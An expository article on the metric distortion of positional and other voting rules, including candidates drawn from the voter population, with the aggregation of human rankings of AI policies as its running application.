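# Distortion of Positional Voting Rules with Candidates Drawn from the Voters, and Their Use in Choosing AI Policies from Rankings

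## What does the distortion of a voting rule measure?

Distortion is a measure from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It compares the option that wins a vote with the best option available and expresses the gap as a ratio. A distortion of 1 means that the best option won. A distortion of 3 means that people are, on average, three times as far from the winning option as they would be from the best one. The best option can lose even when voters are honest and the count is correct, because most ballots record only the order in which a voter ranks the options.

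Suppose a company has five versions of an AI system, each with its own policy (its rule of behaviour) for answering medical questions. A few thousand people rank the five, and the company will deploy one. If their rankings conflict, somebody has to turn them into a single choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual training methods treat annotators, the people who supply such judgments, as interchangeable, and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. Where the disagreements are real, training one model on everybody's judgments already aggregates preferences, and it raises the same questions as any voting rule.

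The candidates are the options being ranked, which can be AI policies as well as politicians. The voters are the people who rank them, and the slate is the set of candidates on the ballot. Throughout, m is the number of candidates and n is the number of voters.

### What a ranking leaves out

*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group choosing between pizza, steak and burgers. Alice ranks them in that order, with a mild preference for pizza. Bob submits the same ranking, but he is a vegetarian and pizza is the only option he will eat. A rule that uses only the rankings has to treat Alice and Bob alike.

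The loss can be large even with two options. In their survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) describe an electorate of n voters in which half prefer a to b and half prefer b to a. The ballots are symmetric, so suppose that a wins. A voter's utility for an option is a number for how much they value it. If the supporters of a are nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the supporters of b value b at 1 and a at 0, then total utility is about n/4 for a and 3n/4 for b, so choosing a loses about two thirds of the utility that b would have provided.

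Recruiting more voters does not help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison from each person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences, because each option wins half the comparisons in both. Social choice theorists mostly ask people for rankings rather than numerical utilities, because putting options in order is much easier than attaching a consistent number to each, and people may not know their own utilities.

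Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 as the worst-case loss of total utility from using limited information such as rankings. In *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015) introduced a metric version that uses distances instead of utilities.

### Voters and candidates as points

In the metric form, every voter and every candidate is a point in some space, and the distance d(i, x) between voter i and candidate x represents how much they disagree. The space may be a line from left to right or have hundreds of dimensions. The distances only have to be nonnegative, be the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality, which says that going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest.

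The social cost of a candidate is its average distance from the voters:

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(i,x)$$

Write w for the winner and o for the candidate on the slate with the lowest social cost. The distortion of the election is

$$D = \frac{c(w)}{c(o)}$$

Some papers add the distances instead of averaging them, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The candidate o is only the best of those running, so if every candidate is bad, a vote can have a distortion of 1 and still produce a bad winner.

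This ratio describes a single election. To grade a voting rule, theorists can take the worst ratio over all ballots and all arrangements of points that fit those ballots. If the candidates are drawn at random, they can instead average the ratio over the random draws, which gives the expected distortion.

The utility version instead divides the best available utility by the winner's, so 1 is again perfect. The two versions can give the same rule very different distortions. According to the 2021 survey by Anshelevich and colleagues, the Borda count, a rule defined below, has unbounded distortion when each voter's utilities need only be non-negative and sum to 1. Under the metric version, its worst case is bad but finite, at 2m − 1.

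### Positional rules

A positional rule gives each candidate points for its place on each ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates*, number the places from 0 at the top to m − 1 at the bottom and scale the points so that the top place earns 1 and the bottom place earns 0. A lower place never earns more than a higher one. For any list of points s(0), …, s(m − 1) whose first entry is larger than its last, the scaled version is

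$$g_m(k) = \frac{s(k) - s(m-1)}{s(0) - s(m-1)}$$

The scaling does not change the order of the candidates' totals. Every voter ranks every candidate, so it shifts all the totals by the same amount and shrinks them by the same factor.

Plurality gives 1 point for the top place and nothing for the rest. Veto gives 1 point for every place but the last, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate. The k-approval rule gives 1 point for each of the top k places. The Borda count lowers the points in equal steps down the ballot, with g(k) = 1 − k/(m − 1). For four candidates, the usual points 3, 2, 1, 0 are rescaled to 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0.

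The choice among these rules can matter a great deal. Take seven voters and four candidates, A to D, with these ballots:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | D | C | B |
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | B | C | D | A |
| 1 | C | B | D | A |
| 2 | D | B | C | A |

The four rules produce four different winners:

| Rule | Points by place | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
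| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | B |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | C |
| Borda | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 3 | 3 2/3 | 3 1/3 | 4 | D |

A has the most first-place votes and also the most last-place votes. C wins under veto because nobody puts it last, although only one voter puts it first.

The ballots alone cannot show which candidate is best. The 2015 paper by Anshelevich and colleagues proves that, for any set of ballots and any candidate X, some arrangement of points yields exactly those ballots and gives X the lowest social cost, unless every voter ranks X below the same rival. None of the four candidates is in that position, so each could be the best choice for these seven people. Rankings identify the best candidate with certainty only when all voters agree on their first choice, so the theory measures how far from the best a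 rule's winner can be instead of seeking a rule that always finds the best.

### An election with a distortion of 3

The standard example needs only two candidates on a line. *Of the People* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) describes it in political terms. Just under half the voters are on the left, at −1, and just over half are slightly to the right of the centre, at a small positive number ε. The candidates are at −1 and 1.

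A centrist voter is 1 − ε away from the right-hand candidate and 1 + ε away from the left-hand one. The difference is tiny, but a ballot has no room for "tiny", and the right-hand candidate wins by a small majority. Ignoring ε, the social costs are

$$c(1) \approx \tfrac12\cdot 2 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = 1.5, \qquad c(-1) \approx \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = 0.5$$

and the distortion is 3. The left-hand candidate would have suited half the population perfectly and left the other half hardly worse off than they are with the winner.

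This applies to every positional rule. With two candidates, they all give 1 point for first place and 0 for last, so plurality, veto and Borda all reduce to a majority vote. In the 2015 paper, Anshelevich and colleagues split the voters exactly in half, so that the ballots favor neither candidate, and then place the voters so that the rule chooses the worse one. Every deterministic rule (one that always returns the same winner for the same ballots), however elaborate, therefore has a worst case of at least 3.

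With two candidates, 3 is also the largest distortion a majority vote can have. Let L be the distance between the winner w and the better candidate o. By the triangle inequality, a voter who prefers w is at least L/2 from o, since otherwise she would be nearer to o than to w. At least half the voters prefer w, so c(o) is at least L/4. Voters who prefer w are no farther from w than from o, and each of the others, at most half the population, is at most L farther from w than from o. So c(w) is at most c(o) + L/2, which is at most 3c(o). The winner can be much worse than o only if the two are far apart, but then the voters who chose w are also far from o, which raises c(o).

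### Candidates drawn from the voters

The right-hand candidate in the example stands at 1, where there are no voters. Cheng and colleagues identify this as the likely cause of the high distortion, and propose studying representative candidates, whose positions are drawn independently at random from the distribution of the voters. For AI policies, this would mean assuming that each policy on offer sits at the position of a randomly chosen member of the population, as if that person had written it to suit herself.

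Under this assumption, the distortion in the example is 1 in every draw. The voters occupy only two positions, −1 and ε, so no candidate can be at 1. About half the time both candidates come from the same position, and either winner is equally good. Otherwise one comes from each position, and the candidate at ε wins. That candidate is also the slightly better choice, since slightly more than half the voters are at ε.

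The bad contest can happen again only if some voters move to 1, but having supporters near the winner makes the contest less harmful. If a tenth of the population moves there from the centre, candidates at −1 and 1 meet in about one draw in ten, and the candidate at 1 still wins. The voters' average distance is now about 1.4 from the winner and 0.6 from the loser, a ratio of 2.3. As more voters move, the contest becomes more frequent but less harmful, so it is nearly as harmful as before only when it hardly ever happens. Expected distortion weights the harm by the frequency, so it is far below 3 here.

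Drawing candidates at random from the voters improves distortion on average, but an unlucky draw can still produce a bad election.

### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that every voter reports her true ranking by distance. Cheng and colleagues make this assumption, as does most work on distortion, and the 2015 paper leaves untruthful voters to future research. With two candidates the assumption matters little, because a voter has nothing to gain by voting for the one she likes less. With three or more, she may gain by misreporting her ranking. In the table above, the voter whose true order is C, B, D, A gets her third choice, D, under the Borda count. If she reports B, C, A, D instead, B rises to 4 points, D falls to 3 2/3, and she gets her second choice, B.

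Annotators can have the same incentive. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two methods for training a model on comparisons from people with diverse preferences, and finds that neither is strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can gain by misreporting. For one of the methods, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case bring the welfare of the trained policy close to zero while a much better policy exists. A worst-case proof doesn't show how often paid annotators would misreport, but sincerity is still worth checking in each case, particularly if the annotators have a stake in what the model will do.

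A second assumption is that social cost is the right thing to minimize. Social cost is an average, so it treats one person's distance as comparable with another's and lets a large loss for a few cancel small gains for many. Other goals can rank the same outcomes differently. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies the utilities together prefers the first. The 2015 paper by Anshelevich and colleagues also studies the cost to the median voter. By that standard, the majority in the election on the line picked the better candidate, because the median cost is 1 − ε for the right-hand candidate and 1 + ε for the left-hand one. The distortion of 3 is a fault only if the left-wing voters' large loss should outweigh the centrists' tiny gain. Most people probably think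 it should, but that is a moral premise that doesn't follow from the geometry.

Finally, nobody observes the distances. Cheng and colleagues doubt that voters could report them accurately, especially since the space is mainly a modelling tool and not an actual object. So nobody can compute the distortion of a real vote from its ballots, but a theorem can give a bound that holds wherever the points lie.

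Richer ballots recover some of the missing information, but the worst-case guarantee may improve only slightly. Abbaszadeh and colleagues let voters mark a preference between neighbouring candidates on their ballot as strong when the distance to the nearer candidate is at most a fraction α of the distance to the farther one. If the marks are optional, the best worst-case guarantee for a deterministic rule stays at 3, because voters may leave them out. If voters must mark every such gap, rules can do better, and the rule they design does much better when every voter has a strong gap near the top of her ballot. But they also show that with ten candidates and α = 1/2, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below about 2.88.

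## How badly can positional rules fail when anyone can be a candidate?

With two candidates, every positional rule is a majority vote, and its distortion never exceeds 3. For three or more candidates, Anshelevich and colleagues proved in 2015 that the worst-case distortion with m candidates and n voters is 2m − 1 for plurality and the Borda count, and 2n − 1 for veto and for k-approval with k between 2 and m − 1. They also constructed elections that reach these bounds, so the bounds cannot be lowered. With 20 candidates, plurality and Borda can elect someone 39 times as far from the voters, on average, as the best candidate. With 1,000 voters, veto can elect someone 1,999 times as far, even if only three candidates are running.

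These results put no restriction on the candidates. They can stand anywhere in the space, including places where there are no voters at all.

### How little support a winner needs

The argument that gave 3 for a majority vote works for any level of support. Let p be the share of voters who prefer the winner w to the best candidate o, and let L again be the distance between the two. With p in place of one half, the same steps show that c(o) is at least pL/2 and c(w) is at most c(o) + (1 − p)L, so

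$$c(w) \le \left(\frac{2}{p} - 1\right) c(o)$$

This bound is in the 2015 paper, and *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (Peters, 2026) extends it from single winners to committees. The bound is 3 if half the voters prefer w to o, and 39 if only a twentieth do. The worst case for a voting rule therefore depends on how few voters can prefer w to o while w still wins.

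Under plurality, the winner has at least the average number of first places, so p is at least 1/m. The Borda count gives the same bound. A voter who prefers w to o gives w at most 1 point more than o, and a voter who prefers o to w gives o at least 1/(m − 1) points more than w. For w to win, p must therefore be at least (1 − p)/(m − 1), which simplifies to p ≥ 1/m.

Under veto, a single voter can defeat a candidate who is ideal for everyone else. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 voters are at the same point as o. They rank o first, w second, and a third candidate, who is very close to w, last. The remaining voter is halfway between o and w and ranks o last. Then w gets 1,000 points and o gets 999, so w wins. The same thing can happen under k-approval whenever k is at least 2, because the 999 voters have to approve w along with o.

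Anyone with the ballots can also use the bound to check a particular result. In the seven-voter table of the previous section, D beats every rival by four votes to three, so p is at least 4/7 and D's distortion is at most 2.5, wherever the voters and candidates are. A, B and C each lose at least one pairing by three votes to four, so their limit is about 3.7. A distortion as high as 39 is possible only when nearly everyone prefers the best candidate to the winner.

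### Split votes and decoys

Two elections with 20 candidates on a line show how a rule can fail to reflect such a lopsided preference. The voters are in the same places in both elections.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in both elections | just under 95% | just over 5% | none |
| Candidates, plurality's bad case | 19 near-identical candidates | none | the winner |
| Candidates, Borda's bad case | the best candidate | none | the winner and 18 decoys |

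The voters near 1 are just to the right of it, so they slightly prefer a candidate at 2 to one at 0.

In the plurality election, the voters at 0 have 19 equally good candidates and divide their first places evenly among them, so each gets just under 5%. Every voter at 1 ranks the candidate at 2 first, so that candidate wins with just over 5%. Any candidate at 0 has a social cost of about 0.05, because 95% of the voters are at 0 and the others are 1 away. The winner's social cost is about 0.05 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.95, so the distortion is about 39.

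The Borda count would not elect the candidate at 2 in this example, because that candidate is last on 95% of the ballots and would score almost nothing. For Borda to fail, the crowd of candidates has to be at the other end. The voters at 0 now have one candidate, o, whom they all rank first. The rival w is at 2 with 18 decoys, and every voter ranks w above the decoys. A voter at 0 ranks w second, so she gives o 1 point and w 18/19. A voter at 1 ranks w first and o last, so she gives w 1 point and o nothing. If exactly 5% of the voters were at 1, both candidates would average 0.95 points per voter. With slightly more than 5%, w wins. The voters' average distances to 0 and 2 are the same as before, so the distortion is again about 39.

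The decoys cannot win, since every voter ranks w above them. But they turn the narrow preference of the voters at 1 into a difference of 19 places, while the strong preference of the voters at 0 still counts as one place. Without the decoys, o would beat w by 95% to 5%. Plurality would elect o even with the decoys, because it counts only first places.

In the plurality election, only the winner stands where there are no voters, while in the Borda election the winner and all 18 decoys do. Both constructions depend on that empty position at 2, where no candidate can stand if candidates are drawn from the voters. As Cheng and colleagues point out, rules that look equally bad in the worst case then perform differently. Borda's expected distortion stays bounded however many candidates there are, but plurality's and veto's do not. Crowding can still occur without an empty position, and a slate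 of AI policies may well contain near-duplicates.

Judging candidates by the median voter's distance makes the failures worse. In both elections the median voter is at 0, so her distance from the best candidate is zero and the ratio is infinite. The 2015 paper finds that plurality, Borda, veto and k-approval all have unbounded distortion by this standard with three or more candidates.

### No list of points avoids the problem

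Since plurality and Borda fail in opposite ways, a compromise between them might seem to be safe. Skowron and Elkind (2017), in *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences*, proved that none is. Whatever points a positional rule assigns, its worst-case distortion is at least

$$1 + 2\sqrt{\ln m - 1}$$

This grows without limit as m grows, so no positional rule has a worst case that stays below a fixed number.

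Their proof uses one family of elections that includes both bad cases above. In this family, z candidates are at 0 with the majority of voters, the other m − z candidates are at 2, and a minority of voters are at 1, as before. Every voter ranks the candidates at 2 in the same order, with w first among them. The candidates at 0 take turns in their places, so they all get the same total. T is the average number of points for the top z places, B is the average for the bottom z places, and g(z) is the number of points for the place just below the top z.

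Each voter at 0 gives a typical candidate there T points and gives w only g(z). Each voter at 1 gives w 1 point and gives a typical candidate at 0 only B. So w wins as long as the ratio of voters at 0 to voters at 1 stays below

$$R(z) = \frac{1 - B}{T - g(z)}$$

and the distortion can come as close as we like to 1 + 2R(z). With z = m − 1, this is the split vote, and plurality has R = m − 1. With z = 1, it is the decoy election, and Borda has R = m − 1. For veto with z = 1 the denominator is zero, so only the number of voters limits the damage.

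To keep R(z) small for every z, the points would have to drop noticeably after each place: the next place would have to earn less than the average of all the places above it, by some gap δ. Adding that next place to the average lowers the average by at least δ/(z + 1). The total fall over the whole ballot is then at least

$$\delta\left(\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m\right)$$

The sum in brackets exceeds ln m − 1, which grows without limit as m increases, but the average starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0. So with enough candidates the gap must be small somewhere, and the corresponding election has a small denominator. A small numerator could offset this only if the bottom places were worth nearly as much as the top one. But then second place would also be worth nearly 1 point, and a single candidate at 0 would be very easy to beat with decoys. The square root comes from balancing these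 two problems.

The lower bound is modest at realistic sizes, at about 3.8 for 20 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for a million. It rules out a constant guarantee for any positional rule, but it doesn't prove that every positional rule is as bad as Borda. Skowron and Elkind show that the harmonic rule, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the ballot, is somewhat better than Borda because its worst case grows no faster than m/√(ln m). It also grows at least as fast as m/ln m, so the improvement is limited. In the split-vote election with 20 candidates, the harmonic rule's distortion can approach 13.6, against 39 for plurality. The best guarantee they prove for a positional rule is still far above the lower bound they prove for all positional rules.

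### What a total of points leaves out

A positional rule uses only the number of times each candidate appears in each place. It ignores how the same voter ranked the other candidates, such as whether the voters who ranked w second ranked o first. Other rules use that information.

The mildest change is single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and recounts the ballots without that candidate. When a candidate at 0 is eliminated in the split-vote election, their supporters' votes go to another candidate at 0, so the majority eventually reunites and wins. Skowron and Elkind prove that the rule's worst-case distortion grows at most in proportion to ln m, far more slowly than plurality's, though it still has no fixed limit.

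Anshelevich and colleagues proved, however, that the distortion of the Copeland rule never exceeds 5. The rule compares every pair of candidates by majority preference and elects the candidate with the most wins. In both bad elections, it elects a candidate at 0.

If the Copeland winner w beats o in their pairwise vote, the distortion is at most 3. If o beats w instead, w must beat some third candidate y who beats o. Otherwise o would beat w and everyone w beats, and would have more wins than w. A majority prefers w to y, so w's total distance from the voters is at most three times y's. For the same reason, y's total is at most three times o's, so the distortion is at most 9. The 2015 paper lowers this limit to 5 by considering the voters who rank o above w and w above y. When y is closer to o than w is, none of these voters can be at o, because from there y would be nearer than w. Their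 distance from o therefore adds to o's total.

Copeland ignores the size of each majority. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) reports that 5 is the lowest distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee if it uses only the winner of each pairing. In *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, Lin and Wang (2026) give a rule that also uses the vote shares and has a distortion of at most 3.8284. They prove that no deterministic rule with this information can guarantee less than 3.1828.

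Borda belongs to this last class too. A candidate's Borda score is the average of its vote shares against the other candidates, so anyone with the pairwise shares can compute it. Borda's worst case of 39 therefore comes from the averaging, not from a lack of information. In the decoy election, o wins 95% of the vote against each of its 19 rivals. The pairwise shares show that the rival w lost heavily to o, with just over 5% of the vote, but w also wins 100% against the 18 decoys, which brings its average slightly above o's 95%.

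### The best rule that names a single winner

Every deterministic rule has a worst case of at least 3, and for five years nobody knew whether any rule could guarantee 3. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, showed that a rule they named Plurality Matching does. Under this rule, a candidate a can win if there is a way to assign each voter i a partner j, possibly herself, so that i ranks a at least as high as j's first choice and each voter serves as a partner exactly once. The hard part of the paper is proving that at least one candidate always meets this condition.

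The bound of 3 then takes one line. Write t for the first choice of partner j. Voter i is no farther from a than from t, and j is no farther from t than from o, so

$$d(i,a) \le d(i,t) \le d(i,o) + d(o,j) + d(j,t) \le d(i,o) + 2\,d(j,o)$$

Every voter appears once as i and once as j, so averaging over the whole electorate gives c(a) ≤ 3c(o). If every voter has a candidate at her own position, as when a group chooses one of its members, d(j, t) is zero and the same argument gives c(a) ≤ 2c(o).

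Plurality Matching rejects both of the bad winners above. In the split-vote election, the voters at 0 rank the candidate at 2 last, so their only possible partners for that candidate are voters who rank it first. Just over 5% of voters do, far too few for the 95% who need them as partners. In the decoy election, the voters at 0 rank w below o, so they cannot be partners for one another, and again only the 5% at 1 are available. Unlike Borda or Copeland, Plurality Matching needs the individual ballots, because its result depends on which preferences occur together in the same voter's ranking.

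A later rule, Plurality Veto, reaches the same bound of 3 and is easier to explain to voters. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those with points left. In the split-vote election, the voters at 0 would quickly use up the points of the candidate at 2.

### Choosing the winner by lot

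A randomised rule chooses the winner by lottery, and its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the winner's expected cost to the best candidate's cost. With two candidates and an evenly split electorate, either candidate can have three times the cost of the other. Tossing a coin gives an expected cost of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 times the best, whichever candidate is best, so it lowers the worst-case distortion in this example from 3 to 2.

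Finding a rule with distortion below 3 for many candidates took much longer. Picking a random voter's first choice guarantees only a distortion of at most 3, as do maximal lotteries, which set the candidates' probabilities of winning so that, on average, no more than half the voters prefer any given candidate to the winner drawn. In 2024, Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu proved the first bound below 3, showing that a rule that mixes a maximal lottery with a second rule has distortion of at most 2.753.

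*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, August 2026) claims a large improvement. Shah's rule generalises maximal lotteries from pairs to groups. If we draw several candidates from a suitable lottery, add any challenger, and ask a random voter for her favourite in the group, the challenger's chance of being the favourite is at most an equal share. Shah also randomises the number of draws among 1, 2, 9 and 10, so the equal share becomes an average over the resulting group sizes.

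Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, have since claimed an upper bound of 2.1248 with a related rule, and they credit Shah's preprint with about 2.136. Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved the best known lower bound for any randomised rule, 2.11264, in 2022. Both upper bounds come from recent preprints whose proofs relied heavily on AI models, with computer checks of the final calculations, so the last digits deserve some caution. The older work also supports the conclusion that lotteries can achieve distortion below 3.

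| Information the rule uses | Best guarantee with a single certain winner | Best guarantee with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| The winner of each pairing | 5 | 4 |
| The vote share in each pairing | between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |
| Complete ballots | 3 | between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |

Rankings within groups of three are enough to close much of the gap between the last two rows. Cai, Frank and colleagues prove that a lottery based only on how often each candidate is the favourite in each group of three can guarantee a distortion of at most 7/3, about 2.33, and that this is the best possible with that information.

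All the lottery figures are averages over the draw, and an individual draw can be worse. For maximal lotteries, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that every candidate with a positive chance of winning has a distortion of at most 4 + √17, or about 8.12. They also show that a rule can keep its average distortion slightly below 3 by drawing with equal chances from a short published list, whose length doesn't depend on the number of voters or candidates.

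## How much does it help to draw two candidates from the voters?

*Of the People*, by Cheng and colleagues, shows that drawing both candidates from the voters lowers the worst-case distortion of a majority vote on a line from 3 to about 1.17. It also shows that the improvement is smaller in more complicated spaces, though its exact size there is unknown. With two candidates, every positional rule is a majority vote, so the improvement comes entirely from how the candidates are chosen.

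The figure of 3 is the ratio in a single election, while 1.17 is an average over the draw. If $p_i$ is the share of voters at location i, and $r_{ij}$ is the distortion when a candidate from i meets one from j, the expected distortion is

$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, r_{ij}$$

The ratio $r_{ij}$ is 1 if both candidates come from the same location or if the better one wins. Although the candidates are random, the bounds below are still worst cases because they are the largest values this average can take over all populations.

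### The worst population on a line

The exact bound is 4 − 2√2, or about 1.1716. The population that reaches it is the earlier example of left-wing and centrist voters with some of the centrists moved to the right. Just under half the voters are at −1, 29.3% are just to the right of 0, and 20.7% are at 1.

A centrist candidate beats either of the others and is also the best choice. The vote goes wrong only when candidates from −1 and 1 meet. The centrists are slightly nearer to 1, so the right-hand candidate wins with just over half the votes. The social costs are

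$$c(-1) \approx 0.293\cdot 1 + 0.207\cdot 2 = 0.707, \qquad c(1) \approx 0.5\cdot 2 + 0.293\cdot 1 = 1.293$$

and their ratio is 1.828. This contest has a probability of 2 × 0.5 × 0.207 = 0.207, so the expected distortion is 0.793 × 1 + 0.207 × 1.828, which is about 1.172.

To see why 20.7% is the worst share, let s be the share of voters at 1 and keep half the voters at −1. The probability of the harmful contest is then also s, and the expected distortion is

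$$1 + s\cdot\frac{2-4s}{1+2s}$$

| Voters at 1 | Distortion of the harmful contest | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.92 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 2.33 | 1.13 |
| 20.7% | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 1.22 | 1.09 |

When 1% of the voters are at 1, the expected distortion is close to the best possible, but in one draw in a hundred the winner is nearly three times as far from the voters as the loser.

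### Why no population on a line is worse

The proof uses the fact that, on a line, the candidate nearer to the median voter always wins. Suppose the nearer candidate is to her left. If the other candidate is farther left, the median voter and everyone to her right prefer the nearer one. If the other candidate is to her right, the median voter and everyone to her left prefer the nearer one. Either group is a majority, because fewer than half the voters are on each side of the median voter.

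When both candidates are on the same side of the median voter, the one nearer the median is also the better choice, because more than half the voters would have to pass that candidate to reach the other. So the majority can choose wrongly only when the candidates are on opposite sides. Each side has less than half the voters, so this happens in less than half of all draws. Since no single contest has a distortion above 3, the expected distortion is below 2.

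To lower the bound from 2 to 1.17, Cheng and colleagues show that any population can be reduced to three locations without lowering its expected distortion. They find the location to the right of the median whose candidates have the highest expected distortion against a random opponent, and move everyone beyond it to that location. This reduces every remaining candidate's total distance from the voters by the same amount. Subtracting the same amount from both parts of a ratio above 1 increases it, so the errors get worse. The same step works on the left.

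Repeating this can make the worst location on each side the outermost one. Candidates from the farther of these two locations from the median lose every contest, so any error there means the voters rejected the better candidate. Moving everyone on that side out to the same location puts voters closer to those losing candidates and farther from the candidates who beat them, which makes the errors worse again.

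The other side may still have several locations. Some can merge with the median without lowering the expected distortion. Any other location can slide along the line towards one of its neighbours. The expected distortion never peaks strictly between the neighbours, so sliding in at least one of the two directions doesn't lower it, and the location eventually merges with a neighbour.

With three locations left, the expected distortion rises as the middle location approaches the halfway point and as the losing end's share approaches one half. That leaves only the share s at the winning end to choose, and the formula above is largest at s = (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.207.

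By the same argument, there is no loss when the population is symmetric about the median voter. A candidate's cost then depends only on the distance from her, so the nearer candidate is always the better one and the expected distortion is 1. The expected distortion can be large only if the population is lopsided, with a compact group on one side and a more spread-out group on the other.

It also needs a ballot without the median voter, who would otherwise win and be the best choice. *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* (Cembrano and Shahkarami, 2026) studies groups on a line that choose from among all their members, so nobody is missing from the ballot. The members' rankings then reveal their order along the line, so a rule can elect the median member. But when the group elects a committee of three or more, and a member's cost is her total distance from everyone on it, no rule can guarantee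 a distortion below 1.0914.

### Independent draws from a different population

The improvement could come from drawing the candidates independently or from drawing them from the same distribution as the voters. Cheng and colleagues separate the two effects by drawing the candidates independently from a distribution that can differ from the voters'. The worst expected distortion is then exactly 2, on a line or in any other space.

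The example keeps the original voters, with just under half at −1 and the rest just to the right of 0. Each candidate is equally likely to come from −1 or from 1. Half the time the candidates come from different places, and the winner's average distance from the voters is three times the loser's. The other half of the time they come from the same place, so their distances are equal and the ratio is 1. The average ratio is (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

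No distribution of candidates can do worse. Suppose that no contest has a distortion above α, and make the pessimistic assumption that the worse candidate wins whenever the two costs are within a factor α of each other. If two locations have costs farther apart than that, contests between them do no harm, and all the candidates at one of the two can move to the other without lowering the average. Once all the costs are within a factor α, a location with an intermediate cost can take on the next higher or next lower cost, again without lowering the average. In the end there are only two costs. If a share p of the candidates has the lower one, two random candidates have different costs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The expected distortion is therefore at most

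$$1 + \tfrac12(\alpha - 1) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

and with α = 3 this is 2.

The fall from 3 to 2 thus has little to do with voting. In the worst case, half the draws offer no real choice, and including them lowers the average. The further fall from 2 to 1.17, when the voters lie on a line, comes from matching the candidates to the voters.

A partial mismatch between candidates and voters can remove this advantage. If the voters stay the same but half the candidates come from −1, 40% from the centre and 10% from 1, where there are no voters, the harmful contest happens in one draw in ten. Its distortion is 3, so the expected distortion is 1.2, which is higher than any population on a line can produce with representative candidates.

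### Beyond the line

With two fixed candidates, the worst case is no worse in a more complicated space than on a line. *On the Distortion Value of the Elections with Abstention* (2018) proves, in a model where voters may abstain, that for any two-candidate election in any space, some two-candidate election on a line has at least as much distortion. Only the voters' distances from the two candidates matter, and the worst combinations of those distances can occur on a line. When the candidates come from the voters, the distances between voters matter too, and a line restricts these severely. For example, on a line, two voters who are each 1 away from a third must be either at the same point or 2 apart.

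Without that restriction, the expected distortion can come as close as we like to 3/2. In the example by Cheng and colleagues, just under half the voters are at one location, the hub. The rest are spread evenly over many outlying places, each at distance 1 from the hub and just under 1 from one another. Every outlying voter slightly prefers a candidate from any outlying place to one from the hub, so an outlying candidate beats a hub candidate by a small majority. The hub candidate's average distance from the voters is about 1/2, while the outlying candidate's is about 1, so the distortion is about 2. About half the draws produce one candidate of each type, and the distortion is about 1 in the rest, so the average is about 1.5.

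With t outlying places, the same calculation gives an expected distortion of 3/2 − 1/(2t), which is 1.45 for ten places. Two outlying places and the hub form a nearly equilateral triangle, so expected distortion in a plane can reach 1.25, more than the maximum on a line. Cheng and colleagues leave open what the maximum is in two or more dimensions.

The example is sensitive to small changes in distance, though. If the outlying places were slightly farther from one another than from the hub, most outlying voters would prefer the hub candidate to any outlying candidate except one from their own place. The hub candidate would then win every contest against an outlying one, and the expected distortion would be 1. The worst population on a line is similarly sensitive, because its centrists must be almost indifferent between the two ends.

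### The gap between 3/2 and 2

Cheng and colleagues' best upper bound for all spaces is 2 − 1/652, or about 1.9985. If every contest had a distortion clearly below 3, the (1 + α)/2 bound would be enough to prove a bound below 2. Some contests can have a distortion close to 3, but the proof shows that this forces the population into a shape for which the average distortion is much lower.

Suppose that the voters' total distance to the winner w is exactly three times their total distance to the better candidate o, and that w and o are 2 apart. Then every inequality in the proof of the bound of 3 must be an equality, so half the voters are exactly at o and the rest are at distance 1 from both candidates. Every voter is therefore at distance 1 or 2 from w, which means no voter is at w. This case cannot occur when the candidates are drawn from the voters.

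The contests that do take place do less harm. A rival who beats o needs the vote of everyone who is not at o. Each of those voters is 1 away from o, so each is at most 1 away from the rival. The rival's cost is then at most 1, against 1/2 for o, and the distortion is at most 2. A contest between two rivals can also elect the worse one, but if one is much better than the other, the better one must be nearly as good as o and does little harm by beating o. Cheng and colleagues go through the cases and find that the average distortion cannot exceed 3/2.

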